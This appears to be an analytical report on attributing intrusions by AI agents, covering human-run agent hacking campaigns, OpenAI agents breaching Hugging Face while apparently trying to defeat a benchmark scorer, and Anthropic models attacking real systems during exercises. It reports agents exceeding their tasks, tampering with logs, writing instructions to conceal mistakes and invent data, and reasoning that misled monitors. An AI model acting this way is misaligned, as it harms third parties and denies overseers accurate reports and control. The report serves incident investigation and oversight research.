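Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep warned against exaggerating what the agents had done. "There's still a human in there somewhere," he said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, arguing that somebody had to choose whom to attack.

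A human who controls an agent can still let it choose what to attack. In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, China, who controlled an agent through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May the agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, tried to break into servers running a program called Langflow. When this failed, it compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a popular automation tool with a severe known flaw. It found about 25,000 n8n systems in China, sampled roughly 100 and identified three with vulnerable versions, but did not get into any.

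Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the initial task. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) goes further and states that no human told the agent to change targets. However, the recovered session is incomplete and the hacker had deleted other files, so any later instructions may have been lost.

The hacker had set the agent up to attack by giving it a custom procedure for finding targets and a tool for bypassing models' safeguards. Researchers learned this because the agent made a mistake. Following a command sent through Telegram, it started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed settings, scripts, target lists and session logs to the open internet. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the hackers were passing to the models. The assessment that the hacker was in Zhuhai relied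 on older methods, including reviewing the person's public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The same hacker also broke into systems by hand. These attacks were more successful and more informative about what the hacker wanted. The hacker returned to a Malaysian government body over several days and took care to hide the traffic. The agent went after Chinese systems indiscriminately, so investigators would have learned little about motive from its choice of targets.

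In October 2026 Reuters reported that the agents of another Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies (carried by NDTV as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*). Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge had been searching for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents. He found about two dozen that people were using maliciously, and could watch them at work.

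The most prolific of these hackers gave instructions in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents tried more than 1,200 sites. Orders could be as direct as "get credit card details", according to ynet's *עם כמה פקודות בסינית וצבא סוכני AI*. Fagerland could read the orders but had more trouble identifying the models. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that they were likely a combination of Claude Code and DeepSeek, but that this is very difficult to determine.

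This campaign is a good test of the signs that Bollinger's interviewees preferred. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours of probing, and one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said that the affected site held only product support information. Fagerland estimated that each successful break-in cost about $50 in model usage, so a criminal can afford to attack sites that will probably turn out to be worthless. An investigator who applied these signs strictly might have seen effort far out of proportion to the goal and concluded that nobody had ordered the attacks.

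A campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, followed a similar pattern. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found that an attacker had built a copy of the software to practise on, drawn up lists of targets, and then used hundreds of agents to break into at least 440 installations. SC Media reports that another company, Blackpoint, learned more about the attacker's methods from files in an exposed directory.

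### What automation reveals about direction

Investigators cannot treat automation as a sign that an agent acted without orders. The Zhuhai agent looked for another way in whenever an attempt failed. So did the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, although its operator had asked it only to research health spending. The two behaved alike because each kept working towards a goal, which the victims could not see.

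Automation may still make it a little more likely that an intrusion was undirected, but how much depends on how often people use agents for their own attacks. Suppose that humans directed 1,000 intrusions, that agents carried out another ten without orders, and that all ten look fully automated. If 5 percent of the directed intrusions, or 50, also look fully automated, then one in six of the automated intrusions is undirected. If half of the directed intrusions look automated, only ten in 510 are undirected, or about 2 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why automation becomes weaker evidence of an undirected act as more criminals and states use agents.

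The campaigns above are a biased sample, so they cannot show the real figures. Researchers found most of them through files that somebody had left exposed, and such files tend to contain evidence of a human operator.

Signs of manual work are more informative, since nobody does manual work in an undirected intrusion. Bollinger and colleagues expect an agent steered by a person to stop and start as it waits for each command. The checks on stolen credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign may have caused such pauses. But continuous activity does not rule out human direction. Fagerland assumed that hackers would need to supervise their agents at least a little, until he watched the Cairn campaigns.

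The best evidence of human direction in these cases was a task that called for a break-in, a false pretext or a tool built for attacking. All of this evidence was on the operator's side, where the victims could not see it. A more careful operator would not leave such files on the open internet, so investigators who find no order cannot infer that none was given. The model's provider may still have a record. OpenAI told Unit 42 that, before the researchers shared their findings, it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the Zhuhai campaign.

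## Developers' records as the link between an agent and its operator

When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems, it did not know whose agents they were. Four days later OpenAI exchanged information with the company and realised that the agents were its own. A developer's records can connect an agent to its operator, which the victim's records rarely can. Attribution was easier here than in most cases because OpenAI was both developer and operator and was willing to admit what it had found.

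### What Hugging Face could tell

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the victim's account. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets for the site. From there, the intruders collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers). The company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The agents appeared to run on software designed for security research.

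Hugging Face could not tell which model the agents used. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers but has had its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's knowledge. Hugging Face's log, like the health ministry's, did not record the agents' instructions, so it could not show whether anyone had ordered the attack.

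Tracing the attack traffic back would have led to the wrong people. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents launched the main attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. That customer was another victim. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents also left commands for the machines they had captured in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, where a script collected them every five seconds.

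Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, which seemed to be connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of AI models' hacking skills. This suggested that the intruders wanted test answers, but a person hoping to cheat on the tests could have sent the agents to get them.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

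On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact a day earlier, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity around Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software packages. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, but at that point nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

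The connection came from files that the agents had stored in somebody's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included credentials and attack code. OpenAI preserved them, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. The staff asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in.

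The two companies might therefore have been investigating the same incident. But some Hugging Face users' credentials had been exposed on the internet, so two unrelated intruders might have picked up the same ones. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname (the server's name on the network) and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation. Unrelated intruders were very unlikely to have all of these in common.

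Each company needed the other's evidence. The hostname alone might have meant that an outside hacker had also compromised OpenAI and was relaying traffic through its server. OpenAI had the credentials but did not know which ones Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely connection the same day and published it on 21 July.

Once OpenAI knew what to look for, its records showed much more than those of the victim, Hugging Face. They showed that an unreleased research model was behind most of the intrusion, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of its techniques and copied small amounts of private data. OpenAI could also date events to the minute. For example, the agents uploaded a doctored dataset at 04:35 UTC on 11 July, and a Hugging Face server opened it and disclosed internal settings at 04:38. Hugging Face could check such times against its own log.

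OpenAI had several warnings before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff followed up an alert, linked it to an ExploitGym run, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. Somebody looking for an attack on an outside company could have identified the agents much sooner from OpenAI's records.

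### What METR and Redwood added

The matching evidence established that OpenAI's agents had broken in, but until 26 August the public had only the company's word that nobody at OpenAI had told them to. On that day OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, published a separate analysis.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers found in six days at OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined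 in anyway. People outside OpenAI were therefore able to read the agents' actions and reasoning themselves instead of relying only on the company's summary.

Access to OpenAI's staff also mattered. Some agents had named themselves after their tasks, which helped connect a message to the agent that sent it. One called itself PHASEONE10841. METR's researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of a name.

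The review had limits as a check on OpenAI. The company supplied the transcripts and chose the range of dates to be reviewed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the range as 7 to 13 July, while METR says it began on 26 June but that nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. The researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

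The review is good evidence that the agents were not following an order to attack Hugging Face, although OpenAI may not have handed over every relevant record. OpenAI's admission is credible even without the review, because the company had little reason to claim responsibility for an intrusion its agents had not committed. Its claim that the intrusion was unintended is more convenient for the company, so independent access to the transcripts matters most for checking that claim.

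### Which records identify an operator

In the Hugging Face case OpenAI held nearly everything. More often an operator uses another company's model, and the records are spread over several organisations:

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and billing data | Who opened the account and who pays for it | The model's provider |
| Prompts | What task the operator set | The operator, and the provider if it hosts the model |
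| Tool calls | Which commands and web requests the model asked for | The operator, and the provider if it hosts the model |
| Network logs | Which machine contacted which, and when | The operator, the victim, and the hosting firms and services in between |
| Run identifiers | Which session or test an action belonged to | Whoever ran the session or test |

A developer that agreed to help the hypothetical health ministry could search its tool-call records for an agent that contacted the ministry's server at 02:14 and later tried the contractor's leaked password. A match would lead to a session, then to an account and whoever pays for it, though the account might belong to a front company. The prompt would help to decide between the four explanations, since "compare hospital spending" would support overreach and "bring back anything saleable" would support criminal direction.

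Investigators can single out one agent only if the operator kept its agents' identities separate. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one Artifactory credential, so the credential alone could not show which of them had acted.

The evidence also has to survive until someone asks for it. OpenAI's reconstruction goes back to a file that an agent wrote on 20 April, three months before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. Some records of OpenAI's own tests therefore lasted that long, but a provider may delete its customers' prompts sooner, for example to protect their privacy. Cleaning up after an attack can also destroy evidence. OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage before bringing a rebuilt one into use. If its staff had just deleted the agents' files from the Organization 1 account two weeks later, they would have lost the credentials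 that led to the match.

Some agents identify themselves to the sites they visit. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the web address where OpenAI publishes the keys for checking that agent's signed requests. Willison explains that the signature covers details of the request, so nobody in between can alter them unnoticed. A site that keeps the signed request has its own evidence that the agent came from OpenAI. But Cloudflare notes that end users can control this agent, and the signature does not identify the user. The signature also doesn't help when an agent gets another website to fetch a page for it, because the request then comes from that website.

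### An attribution from outside

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, linked some attempted hacks to OpenAI without the company's internal records. Its evidence came from urlquery.net, a free service that opens a web address in its own browser and reports what it finds. Agents had used the service to reach sites they could not reach directly. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

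In three cases the agents started with an ordinary search for data and turned to hacking when the search failed. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes how agents probed the University of New Mexico's digital library seven times on 25 and 26 May while trying to get a photograph. On 28 May agents sent 12 probes to Data USA, which publishes US government data. On 20 and 21 June they tried to get a public file of pharmaceutical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When its firewall blocked them, they fetched the file from a server the institute used for testing. The researchers found no evidence that any of the hacking attempts had succeeded.

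Researchers tied the Data USA and Australian probes to a group of agents that other researchers had already found sharing tips through a wiki. Lemieux and Abouzeid base the link on shared targets, tactics and timing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) adds that thousands of urlquery.net requests using one unusual technique were aimed at many of the same data sources as the wiki group, and stopped on the same day. Willison noticed that the group's web traffic seemed to pass through an OpenAI proxy, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

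The clues differ in strength. Agents from two developers might well look for the same statistics, particularly if both developers use the same test questions, but two unrelated groups would be much less likely to stop on the same day. Even so, the clues could only show that the agents belonged together. Transluce could attribute them to OpenAI because the company had already acknowledged the wiki group.

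Transluce was more cautious when it lacked such a connection. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. They found failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) cites researchers as saying that agents made more than 200,000 requests to the American site on 17 June, and that the data they wanted appeared to match a question in a Google benchmark called DeepSearchQA. The match suggests what the task was, but it doesn't establish who set it, because a developer can test its agents on another company's benchmark. Transluce said the tactics were consistent with OpenAI's earlier activity but that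 it did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to the company.

Outside findings can also prompt a developer to check its own records. Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026) reports that, after an alert from Transluce, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company said the agents had seen only public information. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that agents had obtained public data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, using developer credentials they found online.

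Transluce's records were incomplete. On 14 June, agents tried to register a urlquery.net account that would have let them keep their scans private. The researchers therefore could not rule out successful attacks that left no public trace.

### How long identification took

In the best-documented cases, developers took between nine days and several months to link an agent to an intrusion and tell anyone outside the company. The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's incidents to April. Google's Gemini got into one system by guessing a password and into two others with publicly listed credentials, but The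 Straits Times gives no dates.

| Case | Agent's act | Developer identifies its agent | Notice to the victim | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days from first access to notice |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 days from act to notice |
| Security exercises (Anthropic) | From April | Three incidents by 30 July, a fourth by 9 September | No date given | Three to four months from the earliest incident to publication |
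| Gemini test (Google) | No date given | No date given | No date given | Unknown |

Hugging Face, the victim that itself noticed and announced the intrusion, had the shortest known delay. In the Medicare case, detection accounts for only part of the delay, because OpenAI took at least ten days, and perhaps forty, to report what it had found.

None of these accounts describes a government identifying another organisation's agent before the developer or outside researchers did. Australia heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI. The US Department of Education heard about the attempt on its site from Transluce on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. Hugging Face had reported its break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, but the FBI declined to comment to Forlini, so American investigators may have known more than they made public. Taiwan's government recognised that agents had taken part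 in the July campaign against it but did not publicly name their operator.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is a partial exception. In late July it ran 122 tests of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests, such as inventing identities to deceive a software maintainer. The institute operated the agents and held the records, so it did not have to trace them.

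### Where the link breaks

An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends nothing to the developer. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands in Hugging Face's investigation, the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and was pleased that none of the attackers' data or credentials left its systems. An attacker can keep its data from a developer in the same way. If Hugging Face's intruders had used such a model, as the company thought possible on 16 July, there might have been no developer with a matching record. Investigators would have had to look for a hosting firm that rented out the machines, or for the operator's files.

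A developer's records offer little help in identifying an attacker who uses someone else's access to a hosted model. In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported on an agent that the security company Symantec had caught with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent had about 74 tools, for tasks such as stealing databases and installing software to mine cryptocurrency, and could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It was designed to search the internet for exposed AI services and stolen access keys and to run on those, which let its operators avoid paying for a model and stay anonymous. A provider that traced the agent's prompts to a stolen key would find the account of the key's owner, and banning that account would punish another victim.

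Hijacking can expose the attacker's prompts to the owner of the hijacked system. Symantec captured the agent's full instructions, which disguised credential theft as legitimate development work. Like the false pretext in the Taiwan campaign, this disguise suggests that a human was involved but does not identify that person. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was designed to do but not what it achieved elsewhere.

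A developer may also have the records but refuse to search them, or its government may forbid it to answer. OpenAI approached Hugging Face voluntarily, and the two had an answer within a day. Schneier predicts that there would have been "an international crisis" if the model had come from a Chinese company. The victim might then have had a log of 17,000 events and known that the model was Chinese, but received no reply from the developer. It could not safely infer from the silence that the company or its government had ordered the attack, because a developer might also stay silent to protect its customers or its reputation.

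A developer's honest reply may still be wrong. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of its four incidents, although the company was looking for this kind of behaviour. A foreign developer that reports finding nothing may have searched badly, deleted the relevant records or never held them. The injured state cannot tell which without access to the records.

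## Establishing why an AI system acted

Suppose a consulting firm admits that its agent broke into the health ministry's systems, and the developer's records confirm it. Most victims don't get this far. The firm says it asked the agent only to compare hospital spending. The ministry still needs to know why the agent copied 3,000 staff records, because the cause determines whether it is dealing with a crime, a badly run test or a model that may do the same thing again.

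### Six possible causes

Each possible cause suggests where to look for evidence and how to test it. Investigators can remove the supposed cause, run the agent again and see whether the harm stops.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Change that should stop the harm in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit order | A prompt or settings file that asks for the break-in | Delete the order |
| A vague task | A prompt that sets no limits on targets or methods | State the limits |
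| A faulty test environment | False information in the prompt, or a task with no permitted solution | Correct the setup |
| An instruction planted by an outsider | Text in a web page, file or message that the agent read before changing course | Remove the text |
| An objective put in during training | Training records, or the same behaviour on unrelated tasks | Use a version of the model without that training |
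| Means the model chose against its instructions | A clear prohibition that the agent read and then broke | Possibly none, since the limits were already clear |

An order and a planted instruction may contain the same words, so investigators must find out who could write to the place where the agent read them. To tell an order from a vague task, they can look at the wording or, if that is loose, at what the operator expected to happen. If the prompt set no limit, investigators can add one and run the agent again. If the agent then stops, its task was probably vague, but if it carries on, it is choosing its methods against its instructions.

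If the harm continues after investigators have corrected everything in the agent's surroundings, the cause is probably in the model. They must then determine whether someone deliberately trained it to behave this way. The model may behave identically either way, so they need training records and evidence of what the trainers wanted.

Causes can also combine. A faulty test may give a model an opportunity that a better-behaved model would not take.

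### Instructions that no human wrote

Prompts and settings are the easiest evidence to interpret, but not all of an agent's instructions come from people. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an incident during the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When an agent's working text grows too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Some agents' summaries included instructions to conceal mistakes, and one proposed to invent historical data and "be transparent only if asked". The agents often followed these instructions. An investigator who recovered only the later part of such a session might blame the operator for an instruction that the agent had written itself.

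The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents were more useful. Each asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, so nobody had ordered an attack on a real company. But the prompts wrongly told Claude it had no internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. That left a faulty environment, a vague task and the model's own choices as possible causes.

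### Reasoning traces and Anthropic's change of mind

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working out what to do. It looks like a record of motive, and Anthropic initially treated it as one in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). In the incident that later worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One reason it gave was that the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic concluded that the faulty setup had led its models, "arguably reasonably", to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

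In September Anthropic said that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its staff had since shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 percent of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but in context it kept explaining it away.

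Staff also paused the transcript at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged that it might in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when staff described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

A model's reasoning trace can mislead its readers, including other AI models. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but flagged about 50 percent after staff removed the reasoning. An official reading a foreign developer's transcripts could be misled in the same way.

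Anthropic trusts traces and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience with them. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat a trace as the kind of account people give of their conduct, rather than as a report of motive. They also cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A trace can still establish that a model had noticed a prohibition or a real company's name, even if the model's stated reason for continuing is unreliable.

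### Rerunning the incidents

In a rerun, investigators take a transcript up to a chosen point, change one detail and let the model continue many times. This method depends less on the model's own explanation of its behavior.

Reruns gave the clearest result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model had written that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. When rerun from the original transcript, it acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. Anthropic then added a domain registration record showing that the business was years old, and the rate was 67 percent. The rate fell to 23 percent when a banner on the company's system forbade access, and to zero when a note from the operator did. This suggests that the lack of an explicit ban on access mattered much more than any confusion about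 what was real.

Mythos 5 behaved differently. When it was about to publish the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the internet was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead about as often, in roughly 45 percent of reruns. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference. Yet when staff added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The faulty setup therefore contributed to the incident but does not fully explain it.

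Reruns also weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for cautious optimism in July, which was that an internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When staff reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

One weakness of the method is that the model continues from a transcript that already contains its earlier misbehaviour, which Anthropic found affects the results. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. An investigator who finds a clear limit at the start of a long session cannot assume that it still had much influence hours later.

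To avoid this problem, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise and started models from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21 and 22 percent, so the models did not improve steadily over time. All of them faced the same kind of test, which suggests that much of the difference came from the models.

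These test results are poor estimates of how often such harm would occur in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to elicit bad behaviour. Also, whenever a model did serious harm, it had first stated, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake.

### Examining the model and its training

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in English. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. For 44 of these actions, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This might mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence.

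To find out why the model had these tendencies, investigators need its training history. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which had not trained on these tasks, partly because its employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. When it later added more such training to a mid-training copy of the model, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Even with access to the training history, the company found no single root cause.

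METR's outside review of the hacking incidents is still under way, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its staff and to transcripts from beyond the dates of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report concerns the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the review.

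METR wants such investigations to cover training as well. Its questions for investigators, listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which may be longer than a government in a crisis is willing to wait.

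### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The main accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion differ over what the agents were trying to achieve, but none involves a human order to attack.

On 22 July Willison summarised the early public explanation that the model had broken in to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face's forensic report, as Lemieux and Abouzeid summarise it, similarly concludes that the intruder appears to have inferred that the site held reference solutions to the ExploitGym tasks and tried to cheat.

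METR found that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on all the ExploitGym tasks. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. On this account, agents most often joined the attack because they were curious about how the scorer worked and hoped to trick it.

OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task. They had written in their reasoning that the scorer would also require the intended method. The scorer did not check the method, so they were trying to defeat a safeguard that did not exist.

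Evidence that the agents already had answers suggests they were not simply trying to steal them. Hugging Face could see which datasets the intruders opened but not what they had already worked out, so its inference of theft was reasonable. The METR and OpenAI accounts are compatible, since an agent that expected a stricter scorer had a reason to investigate it. But both accounts rely heavily on reasoning traces. A good test would be to tell the agents that only the answer counts and see whether they still attack. METR could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access even for its own researchers.

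The test probably contributed to the attack. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, it had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93 percent of the discussion on the agents' message board concerned those 198. The agents that took part may also not have shared a single motive. One hesitated and went ahead only after another agent posted "GO authorization arrived!", so that instruction was its immediate prompt. Others refused to join because they considered the attack unethical.

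Anthropic tested whether training could produce this kind of attack. It ran eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the incident, and none attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored attacked it in 38 percent of runs. This result makes a similar cause at OpenAI more plausible, but it cannot show what happened in the training of another company's model.

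### Confidence in who and confidence in why

Lemieux and Abouzeid's separate ratings reflect these difficulties. They give a high rating for cause only where researchers have made a controlled comparison or an independent source supports the explanation.

| Incident | Confidence that an agent acted | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | High | Medium, contested |
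| Four security exercises (Anthropic) | High | Medium, revised |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | High | Medium |
| Probing of public data sites (OpenAI in two of three cases) | High or medium | Medium |
| Use of a leaked key, then invented data (OpenAI) | High | Low |
| Instructions to conceal mistakes (OpenAI) | High | Medium |
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer (unknown operator) | Low | Low |
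| Price collusion between agents (academic experiment) | High | High |

Investigators can use logs and matching credentials to establish that an agent acted, but to establish why, they have to know what would have happened under other conditions. This is easiest to find out in an experiment such as the pricing study. Eight of the sixteen entries in the full table have a low rating for cause, and seven of those come from developers' own reports.

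The origin of the blog post is also uncertain. An agent published it after the maintainer closed the agent's proposed change to a piece of software. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, but Lemieux and Abouzeid still have low confidence that the agent acted autonomously.

The ratings are judgements, although both researchers coded every incident independently before resolving their differences. The competing accounts of the Hugging Face incident all concern what the agents were trying to do, so its "medium" rating does not mean that a hidden human order is moderately likely.

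### When misalignment may be deliberate

A state that can influence a developer might have it train a model to be willing to attack foreign systems, then give the model an innocent task. Or the state might give a vague task to a model it knows tends to overreach. In either case a human set up the harm, but the prompt would contain no order to attack, and the trace might contain only the model's own justifications. Reruns could show that the behaviour came from the model, but they would show the same thing if the training had gone wrong by accident.

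Even if all of these records are genuine, investigators might still be unable to tell which of the two explanations is correct. The developer's inability to explain the behaviour would not help much either, because an honest developer might give the same answer as a dishonest one. Anthropic could not find a single root cause with full access to its own model, and foreign investigators would rarely have that much access.

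A pattern of incidents may be more informative than any one of them. An agent that overreaches by accident tends to go where its task leads, as OpenAI's agent did when it was looking for figures on health spending. If a developer's agents repeatedly overreached into the systems of one government's rivals, and the stolen data turned out to be useful to that government, it would be harder to believe that the intrusions were accidental. With only a single intrusion, investigators would need evidence about people, such as instructions to the training team or an informant who knew why the state wanted the model.

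## Weighing the evidence when records can be forged

A government investigating an intrusion may have a server log, a developer's answer and a few transcripts, only some of which suggest that a human ordered it. The government has to combine this evidence into one judgement, knowing that a guilty party may have faked part of it. It can do this with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Nobody has exact numbers for a real intrusion, but an invented example shows how much the judgement depends on whether someone could have forged a record.

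### Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, investigators start with how probable each explanation was before the evidence came in, then give more weight to the explanations that made the evidence likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a defendant whose blood matches blood at a crime scene, when 5 percent of unrelated people would match by chance. If the probability that he left the blood was 1 percent before the test, the match raises it to about 17 percent, because out of 100 such suspects, one left the blood and about five others match by chance. People often ignore the starting probability, which in this case could lead them to conclude wrongly that the defendant is 95 percent likely to have left the blood.

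As a formula, the probability of an explanation H given evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. Investigators get P(E) by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each explanation and adding the products. They then divide each product by P(E) so that the new probabilities add up to one.

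### A worked example

Suppose the health ministry learns that the agent on its server had been active nonstop for days, there and elsewhere, and that nobody has tried to make money from the staff records. The possible explanations are state direction, criminal direction and an undirected act, which here means either overreach or lost control. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The investigators start with a probability of 0.45 for state direction, 0.45 for criminal direction and 0.10 for an undirected act. They estimate that the probability of nonstop activity with no attempt at profit is 0.5 if a state directed the agent, 0.1 if criminals did and 0.8 if nobody did. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.225, 0.045 and 0.08, which add up to 0.35. Dividing each by 0.35 gives updated probabilities of about 0.64 for state direction, 0.13 for criminal direction and 0.23 for an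 undirected act. State direction is now the most likely explanation, even though the evidence fits an undirected act better, because an undirected act had a much lower prior.

A foreign developer then reports that the intruder was one of its own agents in a test run, and the developer's logs match the ministry's. How much this evidence changes the attribution depends on whether a guilty state could have produced the developer's logs.

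| Illustrative probabilities | State-directed | Criminal | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of nonstop activity without profit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| *Result* | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
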